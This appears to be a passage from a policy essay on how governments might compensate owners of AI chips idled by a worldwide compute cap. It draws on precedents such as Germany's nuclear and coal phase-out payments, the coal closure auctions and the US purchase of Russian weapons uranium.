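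Vattenfall is owned by the Swedish state, so unlike its German rivals it could also bring a claim under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy. In 2012 it began arbitration against Germany, seeking about €4.7 billion. The arbitration continued alongside the Constitutional Court case.

The court had given parliament until June 2018 to correct the law. Parliament passed an amendment that year, but the court ruled in *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020) that it had never taken effect. In March 2021 the government agreed to pay the companies a little over €2.4 billion. Vattenfall received about €1.4 billion, RWE €880 million, and EnBW and E.ON much smaller amounts. In return, the companies dropped their legal claims, including the arbitration.

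The arbitrators therefore never decided whether the closures had broken the treaty. Vattenfall received less than a third of what it had sought, but that doesn't show how strong its treaty claim was, because the Constitutional Court had already established that Germany owed it some compensation. The owners waited ten years for payment. A chip bought when the dispute began would have been obsolete by then.

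### How the coal auctions worked

In 2018 the German government asked a commission of companies, unions, environmental groups and coal regions to plan the end of coal power. Scott, Ngo Thuy and colleagues (2022), in *Coal Phase-Out in Germany*, explain that the commission needed a two-thirds majority, which effectively gave each major group a veto, and that it wanted to avoid another round of lawsuits. A law passed in 2020 required coal power to end by 2038. It set up seven auctions for plants that burned hard coal and, from the third round, for small lignite plants. Each auction worked as follows:

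1. The Bundesnetzagentur, the federal energy regulator, announced how much capacity it wanted to close.
2. Owners submitted sealed bids stating the payment per megawatt (MW) they would accept to stop burning coal. The law set a maximum price, which fell from €165,000 in the first round to €89,000 in the last.
3. If owners offered more capacity than the regulator wanted, it divided each bid by the plant's average yearly carbon dioxide emissions per megawatt and accepted the lowest results first.
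4. Each winner received the amount it had bid and had to stop burning coal by a set date, though it could convert the plant to gas or biomass.
5. From the fifth round, if owners offered too little capacity, the regulator made up the difference by banning the oldest plants from burning coal, without payment. From 2027 it uses only such bans.

Suppose one plant's owner bids €60,000 per megawatt and the plant emits 4,000 tonnes per megawatt each year, while another owner bids €40,000 for a plant that emits 2,000 tonnes. The bids work out to €15 and €20 per tonne of annual emissions, so the regulator accepts the €60,000 bid first, even though it is more expensive per megawatt.

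The table combines data from Scott and colleagues with the regulator's announcements, including Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of first tendering process to reduce the production of electricity* (2020) and *Results of third coal phase-out tendering process* (2021). The sums after the first round are calculated from prices and capacities. Where only a range of bids is public, the table gives the lowest and highest amounts the government could have paid.

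| Round | Ceiling per MW | Capacity sought | Capacity bought | Accepted bids per MW | Sum paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2020) | €165,000 | 4,000 MW | 4,788 MW | €6,047–150,000 | €317 million |
| 2 (2021) | €155,000 | 1,500 MW | 1,514 MW | €0–59,000 | Under €90 million |
| 3 (2021) | €155,000 | 2,481 MW | 2,133 MW | €0–155,000 | €219 million |
| 4 (2021) | €116,000 | 433 MW | 533 MW | €75,000–116,000 | €40–62 million |
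| 5 (2022) | €107,000 | 1,222 MW | About 1,000 MW | – | Up to about €110 million |
| 6 (2022) | €98,000 | 698 MW | 472 MW | €98,000 | €46 million |
| 7 (2023) | €89,000 | 542 MW | 280 MW | €45,000–85,200 | €13–24 million |

The energy economists Silvana Tiedemann and Finn Müller-Hansen estimate that the first five auction rounds cost around €700 million (Hertie School, *Coal phase-out auctions have cost Germany only about 700 million euros*, 2023). The last two bring the total to about €765 million, or a little over €70,000 per megawatt.

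Competition held prices down. In the first round, owners offered more capacity than the regulator wanted, and the average payment was €66,259 per megawatt. In the third, the regulator had to accept every bid, and the average rose to €102,799 even though the price ceiling had fallen.

Coal plant owners faced a real threat of closure without payment. The last auction fell short by 262 MW, so the regulator banned coal, without compensation, at the oldest plant on its list, EnBW's Heilbronn 7, which had a capacity of nearly 780 MW. A successful bid for that plant at the ceiling price would have been worth about €69 million. Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of final coal phase-out tendering process* (2023) lists 41 plants that won payment and three, totalling 1.4 GW, that the regulator closed without payment.

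### Did Germany pay for plants that were closing anyway?

Coal plants were already losing value when the auctions began. The price of a European permit to emit a tonne of carbon dioxide rose from about €15 in 2018 to €30 by the first auction and €50 by the third. Cheap wind and solar power also reduced the hours that coal plants could run profitably. The government did not owe owners anything for these losses, but it could end up paying for them through the auctions.

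Srivastav and Zaehringer (2024) note in *The Economics of Coal Phaseouts* that winners of the first round had to stop selling coal power one month after the award, which suited owners who had already planned to close. Scott and colleagues suspect that a few owners kept loss-making plants open in the hope of winning. Fixed running costs were about €30,000–50,000 per megawatt a year, so if a plant was narrowly failing to cover them, a payment of €66,000 per megawatt could easily justify another year of losses. They consider this risky and doubt that it was common.

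Judging by the bids, the auctions limited the problem without solving it. Some owners bid zero in the second and third rounds, presumably because they expected no further profit from coal and wanted to be sure of winning. But winners received whatever they had bid, so an owner who guessed rivals' bids well could ask for far more than closure would cost. In the first round, RWE received €216 million for two plants, or about €139,000 per megawatt, while the other nine winning units averaged about €31,000 per megawatt.

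The auctions also closed some of the newest plants first. Vattenfall's Moorburg plant, opened in 2015, and RWE's Westfalen plant, opened in 2014, made up about half the capacity bought in the first round. Modern plants ranked better because they ran for more hours and so emitted more per megawatt. The falling price ceiling gave their owners another reason to bid early. Older plants then ran more to replace the lost output.

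### When the market moved faster than the ceiling

Parliament had fixed the ceilings in 2020, before Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up energy prices. Germany's average wholesale electricity price rose from €30.50 per megawatt-hour in 2020 to €235.40 in 2022. A plant that earned €25 more than its costs on each megawatt-hour and ran for 4,000 hours would have made €100,000 per megawatt of capacity in a year, more than the ceiling in the sixth round. So owners held back, and the regulator bought less than it wanted in each of the last three rounds.

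The government also needed some of the plants back. Frontier Economics' *How (not) to auction the phase-out of coal* reports that by January 2023 it had let 12 units, with about 40% of the capacity bought in the auctions, return to the market temporarily. The consultancy argues that the government should have linked the auctions' price ceilings to electricity prices, or let owners quote different prices for different closing dates. It would have preferred a fixed total of tradeable permits to burn coal, so that owners could save permits for years when power was scarce.

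### A negotiated price for lignite

Germany negotiated payments of €2.6 billion to RWE and €1.75 billion to LEAG for closing their large lignite plants, rather than auctioning the closures. The two companies owned about 90% of the country's lignite capacity, too much for real competition, and each plant depended on a nearby mine that the company had to plan decades ahead. Based on the plants listed in the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2024), the payments come to about €280,000 per megawatt, roughly four times the average in the auctions. This comparison exaggerates how much more generous the lignite payments were, because they also cover mine restoration and support for workers, and lignite is cheaper to burn than hard coal.

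Critics objected that the government had published no formula for these sums, and that rising carbon prices might have closed the plants anyway. The European Commission, which polices subsidies by member states, opened an investigation in March 2021. It doubted the assumption in Germany's first calculation that the plants could run for another 48 to 70 years. It also questioned the use of 2018 price forecasts, which did not account for later increases in the carbon price.

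The government replied that lignite plants had low running costs, so renewable energy alone would not push them out of the market quickly enough. It also argued that closure without compensation would interfere more severely with the owners' property, and that a high carbon price might close many plants suddenly and endanger the power supply. In December 2022 it submitted a new calculation for RWE that left out all profits after 2026. Even so, eight plants would lose profits worth €2.2 billion in present value, compared with €1.7 billion for the payments, which RWE would receive in instalments up to 2029. The Commission approved the RWE deal a year later.

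The new calculation resolves the complaint about distant forecasts, but it does not show that the original sum was sensible. Parliament set the €2.6 billion in law in 2020, when electricity was cheap. The calculation used market prices from shortly before each plant closed or, for those closing later, from autumn 2022, during the energy crisis. If prices had stayed at their 2020 level, the same method would have produced a much smaller loss.

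RWE would also have recovered the cost of most of its plants by the time they closed. It expected 14 of the 16 to have no book value, and the other two to have about €570 million between them in 2030. Most of the payment therefore covered future profits and the cost of closing mines early rather than unrecovered investment. In October 2022 RWE agreed to close its three newest units in 2030 instead of 2038 for no additional payment. The government said the company would make up much of the loss by running two older units for another 15 months while prices were high.

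For LEAG, the Commission insisted on a method that adjusts to the market. About €1.2 billion covers workers and mines, and up to €550 million covers lost profits, according to World Energy. Officials will use a formula to calculate the lost profits when each plant closes, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*. If coal has become unprofitable by then, LEAG will receive less. The Commission approved this arrangement in November 2025.

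### What a falling payment does to an ageing chip

An owner deciding when to close compares the fall in the payment with what the asset would earn in the meantime. Waiting pays if:

Earnings while waiting > payment now − payment later

Suppose a chip will earn $15,000, $10,000 and $5,000 over its last three years, after running costs. It is worth $30,000 today if interest is ignored. The table shows the owner's total income under four payment schedules.

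| Payment offered now, after one year and after two | Give up chip now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000, $30,000, $30,000 | $30,000 | $45,000 | $55,000 |
| $30,000, $20,000, $10,000 | $30,000 | $35,000 | $35,000 |
| $30,000, $15,000, $5,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| $30,000, $12,000, $2,000 | $30,000 | $27,000 | $27,000 |

If the payment is fixed, the owner does best by waiting until the chip is nearly worthless before handing it over. Even a payment that falls by a third of its original value each year encourages delay, because the chip earns most when it is new. The owner hands the chip over immediately only if the payment falls faster than the chip's value. A threat of closure without payment also makes waiting less attractive. Under the third schedule, a one-in-four chance of receiving nothing after the first year would reduce the expected income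 from waiting to $26,250.

The price ceiling in Germany's closure auctions fell by 46% over seven rounds, which took less than three years. That is a steep fall for a coal plant that might run for 40 years, but a server with a six-year life loses half its book value in three years anyway. A chip buyback on the German timetable would therefore give owners little reason to hurry. A steeper schedule would also be risky, because a sudden rise in rental prices could make it worthwhile to keep the chips running, as high power prices did for coal plants in 2022.

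### Separating the law's effect from the market's

Suppose a cluster is worth $100 million when governments begin to discuss a cap. Better chips then reduce its value to $70 million, and the cap reduces it further to $40 million. The cap caused only $30 million of the loss, but the owner has an incentive to claim the full $60 million.

Germany's revised calculation for RWE estimated what the plants would have earned without the closure law. It took electricity and carbon prices from futures contracts, in which buyers and sellers agree prices for later delivery. Closing plants makes electricity scarcer and more expensive, so the calculation reduced the electricity price by 1.7% for 2023 and 3.2% for 2026. Without that correction, RWE's claim would have included price increases caused by the closures.

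A regulator could do something similar for chips, using rental contracts signed before anyone expected a cap. The forecast would be shorter than for coal, because chips have only a few years of useful life left. But the correction would have to be much larger, because a worldwide stock cap could double rental prices. No uncapped market would remain for comparison. LEAG's formula would have the same weakness if officials applied it to chips without correcting the market price, because the cap would raise that price and inflate the owner's apparent loss.

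An auction avoids much of this work, because owners who exaggerate their losses risk losing to a cheaper bid. But it needs enough competing owners, and five companies hold most of the world's AI compute. Where a few companies own most of the coal plants, Srivastav and Zaehringer suggest that other tools may work better, such as rewards for scrapping or converting plants, or a tradeable limit on the coal they burn. A government could also negotiate, but the owners would know more than officials about the cost of closing. Alberta negotiated with three major private owners of coal plants and set aside just over a billion Canadian dollars to compensate them.

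## What compensation for compute could look like

Governments have handled losses like these in very different ways. The table compares the earlier cases and adds the American purchase of uranium from Russian nuclear weapons.

| Case | Who held the asset | Basis for allotting rights | Who paid the owners | How much | Did the limit hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Bitcoin mining, 2021 | Private miners | None, a complete ban | Nobody | Nothing | No, China had a fifth of world mining by January 2022 |
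| Nvidia's H20 chips, 2025 | Nvidia | Export licences | Nobody | Nothing, apart from about $800 million less tax | Washington reversed it within months |
| Capital ships, 1922 | Governments | Existing strength, including half-built ships | Each government bore its own loss | Modest sums to a few British shipbuilders | Largely, until the treaty expired in 1936 |
| CFCs in the United States | Chemical companies | Business in 1986 | Customers, through higher prices | $7.2 billion in expected extra profit, before the tax | Yes, with some smuggling |
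| CFCs in China and India | Factory owners | Output in 1995–1997 | Richer states | $232 million | Yes at first, but illegal production appeared in China after 2012 |
| German nuclear plants | Power companies | Allowances agreed in 2002 | Taxpayers | €2.4 billion | Yes |
| German coal and lignite plants | Power companies | Sealed bids, or negotiation for large lignite plants | Taxpayers | About €5.1 billion | Mostly, though some plants returned during the energy crisis |
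| Russian weapons uranium, 1993–2013 | The Russian state | A fixed quantity, 500 tonnes | American power companies, through an intermediary | Up to $17 billion | Yes, after several delays |

Compensation tended to go to owners who could sue, refuse or keep producing. The size of a loss did not reliably predict who would be compensated. Germany paid nothing for the largest loss its nuclear companies suffered, and the Chinese miners had no way to claim anything.

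Evasion was worst where owners could hide the asset and gained nothing by declaring it. A small cluster of AI chips is easy to hide, like a mining machine, but a large data centre is as visible as a power station. Governments may therefore need to pay owners of small clusters to declare them. They would pay for large data centres mainly to satisfy a court or win support.

All the sums are small compared with the cost of AI hardware. The $17 billion paid for Russian uranium over nearly two decades is less than Fitzgerald's four companies expect to spend every nine days in 2026.

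### Five instruments applied to chips

| Instrument | Total capacity | Cost to the public | Likely gaming | Balance between states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption of existing stock | Unchanged, then falls if owners cannot replace old chips | No payment, but customers face higher prices | Buying chips before the rule starts | Preserves the leader's share |
| Tradable shares from a past baseline | Falls to the sum of the shares | None if governments give shares away, a gain if they sell them | Inflating the baseline | Follows the baseline at first, then whoever can pay most |
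| Closure auction | Falls by the amount bought, if owners cannot replace it | Depends on the bids | Bidding high where few owners compete | Shrinks most where chips earn least |
| Fixed-price buyback | Hard to predict | The price times the number of sellers | Buying or keeping chips in order to sell them | Shrinks most where chips earn least |
| Conversion to permitted use | Unchanged, but less of it can train large models | Inspection and refitting | Disguising training as permitted work | Preserves a lead in running models |

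Exempting existing chips would avoid most fights with owners, but the capacity that worries governments would keep running. Shavell (2008) gives two reasons why it is sometimes right to let people keep to an old rule. Adjusting to a new rule is costly, and where people already complied with the old one, the new rule adds only a further benefit. For example, if a factory's filter already removes 80% of its smoke, replacing it with one that removes 90% would help the public only a little. The first reason applies to data-centre owners, but the second hardly does, because they have never had to comply with an earlier compute cap. Delay would also enlarge the exemption. At Emberson's estimated growth rate, an exemption that began a year later would cover more than three times as much capacity.

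Tradable shares would reduce capacity without public money. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose a system for AI computation and describe the usual formula for grandfathering:

Allowance = reduction factor × past use

Suppose two owners each ran 100 chips in the baseline year and the factor is 0.6, so each may run 60. One earns $20,000 a year from each chip and the other $8,000. Without trade, each idles 40 chips, and together they lose $1.12 million a year. If the first owner buys 40 rights from the second, only the less profitable chips are idle, and the joint loss falls to $640,000. Both owners gain at any price between $8,000 and $20,000 a right. But the rights would go to whoever earns most from a chip, and that may well be the leading developers that the cap was meant to restrain.

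Bornstein and Bedi want to cut emissions and help smaller companies compete, so parts of their design are a poor fit for a safety cap. Their main alternative to grandfathering is benchmarking, which gives each company allowances based on its output and an efficiency standard. Allowances then grow with output, and companies profit by finding methods that need less compute, the same progress that forces a safety cap to fall. They think grandfathering encourages efficiency less, which would be an advantage under a safety cap. They also explain that carbon markets give allowances away partly to stop companies from moving to places with laxer rules. That reason would be weaker under a worldwide cap, because companies would have few such places to go.

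Governments could sell the shares instead. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) treats Plan A's auction of permits for new compute as equivalent to a tax on compute that funds a basic income. A few owners would still hold the hardware, but the public would share the proceeds. Companies would find the charge hard to evade because they would pay it before building. An auction that covered existing chips, however, would make owners pay to keep using what they had already bought, which is the opposite of compensation.

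The baseline would be the hardest part for states to negotiate. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of Plan A, finds no obvious compromise between China and the United States on limiting robots. A per-person limit would reduce China's lead, and the United States would object to a limit based on existing numbers. For chips, the two countries would probably swap positions. Sharing 90 units of compute in proportion to existing stock would give the United States 75 and China 15, while sharing them by population would give the United States about 18 and China 72.

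A closure auction for chips would need to rank bids by price per unit of computing capacity. A bid of $2,000 for an old chip with a quarter of an H100's speed is worse value than a bid of $6,000 for an H100, because it amounts to $8,000 per H100-equivalent. Governments would also have to stop the winners from replacing what they sold, or the auction would help companies pay for newer chips. A single worldwide auction would buy mostly from states whose chips earn least, which could widen the leader's advantage. Separate auctions with a fixed target for each state would avoid this, but each would have even fewer bidders.

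A voluntary buyback at a fixed price has a similar weakness. If a government offers $12,000 for a chip, an owner who expects to earn $15,000 from it will refuse, while one who expects $5,000 will sell. Owners will therefore sell the least useful chips first and the clusters that train leading models last, if at all. A fixed price works better for hardware that officials cannot find, because an owner can respond to it without revealing anything beforehand.

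Conversion costs owners least, because they keep their chips and most of their customers. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given before MIRI published its draft, Scher (2025) points out that allowing inference works only while nobody has trained a dangerous model. Running such a model could be as harmful as training it, so once one existed, governments would have to restrict inference as well. Owners who had accepted conversion instead of payment would then have a strong case for compensation.

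### A $168 billion buyback

Suppose a group of companies owns chips that cost $600 billion and have 70% of their useful life left, so their book value is $420 billion. If a stock cap idles 40% of the chips, evenly across all ages, it strands $168 billion, and buying back the idled chips at book value would cost the same amount.

Market value could be much higher or lower than book value, depending on the valuation date. During a shortage, used chips might sell for 25% more than book value, which would raise the bill to $210 billion. Once governments had announced the cap, the price might fall to half of book value, and the bill would be $84 billion. Owners would call the lower figure unfair, because the governments' own announcement would have lowered the price.

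Chips age quickly, so waiting two years would be cheaper if companies bought no more in the meantime. If chips last six years, the fleet would then have about 37% of its life left, and idling 40% of it would strand only $88 billion. But if companies spend another $300 billion a year, the fleet's book value rises to $720 billion.

| Basis of payment for 40% of the fleet | Cost |
|---|---|
| Book value now | $168 billion |
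| Market value before the cap, 25% above book | $210 billion |
| Market value after the announcement, half of book | $84 billion |
| Book value in two years, with no new purchases | $88 billion |
| Book value in two years, with purchases of $300 billion a year | $288 billion |

The option in the last row would also improve safety much less, because 60% of a fleet twice the size would still be running. To match an immediate cut, governments would have to idle 70% of the larger fleet, even if newer chips offered no more computing per dollar. That would cost about $500 billion, so waiting saves money only if governments freeze purchases first.

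The owners might also recover part of the $168 billion through scarcity rent. If the cap raised rental prices by a third, the 60% of chips still running would bring in four-fifths of the fleet's former income. Assuming that the fleet's value follows its income, the owners would have lost only about $84 billion, and a government that ignored the price rise and paid them $168 billion would leave them richer than they were before the cap.

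#### The cut-off date

A buyback can give companies a reason to buy chips they would not otherwise buy, much as the HFC-23 credits rewarded factories for making more waste. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and earns $10,000 in its first year. If everyone knows that the government will then pay the chip's book value of $25,000, the buyer makes a safe profit of $5,000. If the government excludes chips delivered after the announcement, the same buyer must leave the chip idle after earning $10,000 and loses $20,000, less any resale value, so a company that expected the cap would stop buying.

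The cutoff date for compensation would have to be no later than the day of the announcement. At their 2026 rate, the four companies buy about $119 billion of servers every three months. If governments gave three months' notice and later bought back 40% of those servers at book value, the notice period would add about $47 billion to the cost of compensation, even if nobody rushed to buy more.

Delivery dates would be easier to check than order dates, because manufacturers keep sales records and companies can sign orders they don't intend to complete. But a rule based on delivery would exclude chips that a company had promised to buy but not yet received. Governments could pay the cancellation fees for those orders, which would usually cost less than buying the finished chips.

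The Multilateral Fund uses the same approach. According to UNEP, the Fund's guidelines for reducing HFCs, the refrigerants that replaced many ozone-damaging gases, set a cut-off date for the factory capacity that can qualify for money.

A cut-off date cannot stop companies from building before the date is announced. If politicians discuss buybacks for a year, companies may guess that a date is coming and buy early. A government could respond by choosing an earlier date, such as the day the bill was introduced, but that would exclude owners who had built for ordinary business reasons. Companies might also gamble that lobbying would move the date.

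### When the biggest losers are rich

A fund for compute would largely move money from poorer states to rich ones, the reverse of what the Multilateral Fund did. If the $168 billion loss fell in proportion to computing capacity, American owners would lose $126 billion, Chinese owners $25 billion and everyone else $17 billion. If all states paid into the fund according to the size of their economies, the United States would contribute roughly a quarter, $42 billion, and its companies would receive three times as much. The other $84 billion for American companies would come from abroad, much of it from countries with lower incomes and hardly any AI data centres. That $84 billion is more than 350 times what the Multilateral Fund agreed to pay China and India to stop making CFCs.

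Each state could compensate its own compute owners, which would avoid payments between states. American taxpayers would then bear most of the cost of an agreement that protected everyone. The payments would go to companies and would not compensate the country for losing its strategic lead. That lead has no market price, and if China offered to buy it, American politicians would probably conclude that it was worth more than the offer.

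Poorer states could also ask for money in return for not building data centres, much as China and India received money for closing factories that the treaty still allowed them to run. A fund to compensate both groups would have few willing contributors.

### How the United States bought Russia's weapons uranium

For many years, the United States paid Russia, a rival, to give up a military asset. In February 1993 it agreed to buy 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian weapons, enough for about 20,000 warheads. About 90% of the atoms in weapons uranium need to be uranium-235, compared with 4–5% in power station fuel. Russia would dilute the material to the lower level and ship it to the United States as reactor fuel over 20 years.

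Thomas Neff, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had proposed the idea in 1991. *Looking Back*, by Pavlov and Rybachenkov, explains why it appealed to both governments. The Soviet nuclear industry was desperate for money, and Western experts doubted that anyone could keep so much weapons material secure. Neff suggested diluting the uranium in Russia, which would keep nuclear workers employed and protect secrets about its composition.

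GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors, put the deal's expected value at $12 billion. About $8 billion was for enrichment, the work of concentrating uranium-235, and $4 billion was for the natural uranium that the fuel would normally require. The opening price was $82.10 per standard unit of enrichment. The Russian state company Tenex sold the fuel to the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), which resold the enrichment to power companies, on average for more than it had paid. American electricity customers therefore covered most of the cost.

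| Year | Weapons uranium due (tonnes) | Weapons uranium diluted (tonnes) | Paid for enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 10 | 6.1 | $92 million |
| 1996 | 12 | 12.0 | $182 million |
| 1997 | 18 | 13.4 | $206 million |
| 1998 | 24 | 19.1 | $300 million |
| 1999 | 30 | 24.3 | $381 million |

Russia was 19 tonnes behind by the end of 1999, mainly because it was receiving only two-thirds of the fuel's value. Timbie (2004), who was in the State Department, explains why in *Energy from Bombs*. American power companies normally bought natural uranium from a mining company and paid USEC to enrich it. When USEC gave them Russian fuel instead, the natural uranium they had supplied was left over. Russia was supposed to receive the value of this uranium, but American trade rules prevented anyone from selling it.

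The rules came from a dispute that began before the deal. Soviet uranium had sold in the United States for up to 70% less than the American product, and in 1991 American producers and a union of enrichment workers complained of unfair pricing. In 1992 the Commerce Department demanded deposits worth 116% of the value of imports, which stopped the trade. A settlement that October allowed unlimited imports of the enrichment in weapons uranium but no new sales of natural uranium while the market price was below $13 a pound, and the price stayed well below that. The American uranium mining industry had fewer than 1,200 workers and produced less than a tenth of what the country used, yet it could use trade law to hold up a major disarmament programme.

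Congress passed a law in 1996 that would let the natural uranium supply a rising share of the American market, from 4% in 1998 to 37% in 2009. Three Western companies negotiated to buy it from Russia, but the talks failed in December 1997, and a second deal collapsed in July 1998. Russia stopped deliveries through much of 1997 and again from late 1998. In September 1998, just before a joint press conference, President Yeltsin told President Clinton that he was going to announce the end of the agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Privatizing U.S. National Security*.

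The United States and Russia settled the matter in March 1999. The United States paid $325 million for the natural uranium from 1997 and 1998 and agreed to keep it, and a similar amount of its own uranium, off the market for ten years. The Western companies received an option to buy most of the later uranium, and Russia could take back whatever they declined.

#### A private buyer and a foreign creditor

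The American government sold USEC to private investors for about $1.9 billion in July 1998. The company then had to earn profits for shareholders while carrying out a national security agreement. In 1999, after fuel prices fell, it considered leaving the programme unless the government paid it $200 million. Officials refused, and USEC stayed. GAO found that the committee overseeing the deal had no plan for replacing the company if it left. Scoblic's *United States, Russia Approve New "HEU Deal" Contract* reports that the two sides replaced the old pricing terms with a market-based price in 2002.

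Russia halted shipments again in May 2000, because a Swiss company with a claim against the Russian government might have persuaded American courts to seize the payments. Clinton issued an order protecting the payments the following month. Creditors could also try to seize compensation that a state received for chips.

Some Russian politicians thought the price was about a tenth of what it should have been. In 1999 the Duma, Russia's parliament, held a hearing on withdrawing from the deal. Rybachenkov, representing the foreign ministry, replied that Russia would still have about 700 tonnes of weapons uranium and that its nuclear industry badly needed the money. The Duma rejected withdrawal.

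The last cylinders of fuel left the Port of Baltimore for USEC's plant in Kentucky in December 2013, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Shipment Completes Megatons to Megawatts Program* (2013). Pavlov and Rybachenkov estimate that Russia earned up to $17 billion from the Megatons to Megawatts deal, or about $850,000 for each potential warhead. In 1999 the deal provided almost 3% of the Russian government's revenue. Over its lifetime, the programme supplied about a third of the enrichment American reactors needed, according to the EIA, the American government's energy statistics agency.

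Pavlov, Rybachenkov and Timbie all worked for the governments that made the deal, so they had some reason to present it as a success. The auditors' figures support their account of the quantities up to the year 2000. But the auditors noted that American officials could not watch Russia dismantle the weapons, which left some doubt about where the uranium had come from. American inspectors did visit the processing plants, and instruments on the pipes later measured the uranium as workers diluted it.

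#### Why chips are harder to buy from a rival

The purchase worked partly because diluting the uranium removed its military value and left something that power companies wanted. Dilution was an inefficient way to make fuel. Timbie calculates that preparing the material used for dilution took about four million units of enrichment work a year, while the resulting fuel contained 5.5 million units. But the extra work made the fuel safe to sell. By contrast, if the United States sold its surplus chips to China, it would strengthen its rival.

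A closer equivalent would be for Chinese companies to buy computing time on American chips that could no longer train large models. American owners would earn some income from the converted chips, and China would have a reason to keep the agreement going. But owners could restore fast links between chips much more easily than Russia could re-enrich diluted uranium, so inspectors would have to stay for as long as the chips worked.

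Russia also sold only part of its uranium, at a time when it was short of money. The owners of most American AI chips are among the richest companies in the world. Russia kept enough uranium for thousands of warheads, but a falling cap would eventually reach the chips these companies value most. The uranium deal shows that rivals can trade for two decades despite serious disputes, but these differences make it weak evidence that money could persuade a rich state to give up a lead.

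### Payment in kind

States could offer one another computing capacity or access to AI instead of money. Scher gives the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent. Under it, most states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return they could use civilian nuclear power. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* notes that states with leading AI companies might share AI's benefits to win cooperation on governance or advance their own interests, as well as to help poorer countries.

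A guaranteed share of permitted capacity would be the most valuable offer. Suppose the world agrees to run 50 units of compute and divides them in proportion to past holdings, so that the United States gets 37.5, China 7.5 and everyone else five. To persuade other states to join, the two leaders double everyone else's share to ten. If they give up the extra five units in proportion to their holdings, the United States contributes about 4.2 units, or roughly 700,000 H100s. At the H100's original price, that would be worth about $24 billion. The recipients would get something they could use immediately, and no government would need to ask its parliament for money.

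Such shares could also favour the leaders. China might accept a slightly smaller share than its population would justify in return for access to American models, or the United States might accept a smaller share in return for a larger reserve of the kind Plan A proposes. But extra compute for one state has to come from another unless the total rises, so states that offer capacity to win agreement may end up weakening the cap.

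Access to models would cost the provider less, because many customers can use the same model. It would also be less secure for the recipient, because if a government's hospitals relied on a model running in a rival's data centre, the rival could switch it off. Running the model on the recipient's own permitted chips would solve that problem, but the provider would then have to trust the recipient with the model weights.

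#### Public purchase of idle data centres

Governments could also buy idle sites and use them for public work. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) proposes this as a response to a collapse in AI investment, not to a compute cap. In a crash, smaller cloud companies and the separate legal entities that own some data centres might go bankrupt. Congress could authorise national laboratories and state computing centres to buy the bankrupt owners' sites at very low prices and create a "public cloud" for researchers and other users. Ramzanali warns public buyers not to bid up the price of stranded assets, and mentions that companies could instead lease their spare computing to government systems.

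Moving idle chips into a public cloud would suit a training-run cap better than a stock cap. Under a training-run cap, a public laboratory could take over an idle training cluster and use it for inference or many small scientific projects. Under a stock cap, every chip in the public cloud would count towards the national limit, so the government would have to switch off someone else's chips to use its own. The public would also take on the cost of electricity, staff and eventual replacement.

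The price would be controversial because the government's own cap would have lowered it, whereas a low price after a market crash reflects bad investments. In the earlier example, if the price of the idle 40% of the fleet had fallen to half of book value, $84 billion would buy it. That would be a bargain for the public and some relief for the owners, but the owners would still have lost $84 billion.

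### The case against paying owners

Many economists would object to compensation even if governments could afford it. Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, argues that the risk that government policy will change is in many ways like any other investment risk. A company that builds a factory accepts that fashions, technology or prices may change, and the public does not usually reimburse it for the losses.

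Compensation can also encourage wasteful investment. Suppose a data centre would cost $100 million and earn $130 million without a cap but only $40 million with one. If investors put the chance of a cap at 40%, the site would earn $94 million on average, so they should not build it. If the government promises to make up any loss, the owner receives $100 million under a cap, and the average rises to $118 million. The company then builds, and taxpayers may have to cover the loss on a data centre that was a bad investment from the start. Adler's *Legal Transitions* summarises Kaplow's argument that relief weakens the incentive to anticipate a desirable change in the law, and that investors can use insurance markets to deal with the risk.

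AI investors have had plenty of warning about compute caps. Campaigners have proposed them since 2023, and anyone who bought chips in 2026 could read several draft agreements first. Owners also keep the gains when government policy helps them, for example when a moratorium protects existing sites from competition. If taxpayers covered the losses but did not share the gains, owners would have an incentive to take more risk. Ramzanali argues that Congress should not rescue AI companies in a crash, but that if it does, the public should get something in return, such as shares.

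Insurance is the weakest part of the argument for compensating chip owners. An insurer can cover a fire in one data centre because other owners keep paying premiums, but a worldwide cap would affect every owner on the same day. Shareholders can protect themselves by owning other assets, though savers in an index fund may have more money in AI than they realise. Workers and towns that depend on a data centre have no easy way to spread their risk. This is a better case for helping workers and towns directly than for paying chip owners.

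Kaplow's objection also matters less if governments pay to secure cooperation they would otherwise lack from those who can block an agreement or hide a cluster. On that view, governments should pay only as much as cooperation requires, however large the owner's loss.

Paying for chips that companies bought before a cut-off date cannot change those purchases. The payment would do damage if it led investors to expect compensation for later purchases too, since a falling cap would bring further reductions. A government that paid at the first reduction would have to convince owners that it would not pay again.

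## Whether the losses make leading powers the main obstacle

People who expect the leading powers to be the main obstacle to a falling cap usually argue that these powers would block it because they have the most to lose. This is true of the United States only if it can stop a cap and wants to do so because of its losses. If the government's real worry was China, paying every data-centre owner in full would achieve little.

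### Who has the power to block a cap

A worldwide cap would have little effect if the United States, which has three-quarters of the world's AI compute, stayed outside it. The country also strongly influences who else can buy chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a Senate committee, said that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most important controllable factor that could let China catch up.

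Many more states could break a cap than could dominate the industry. A state with a thousandth of the world's compute has about 17,000 H100-equivalents. MIRI's draft limits training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP, and those chips, running at full speed, could complete a run of that size in about 16 hours. The lower the cap, the more states could wreck the agreement.

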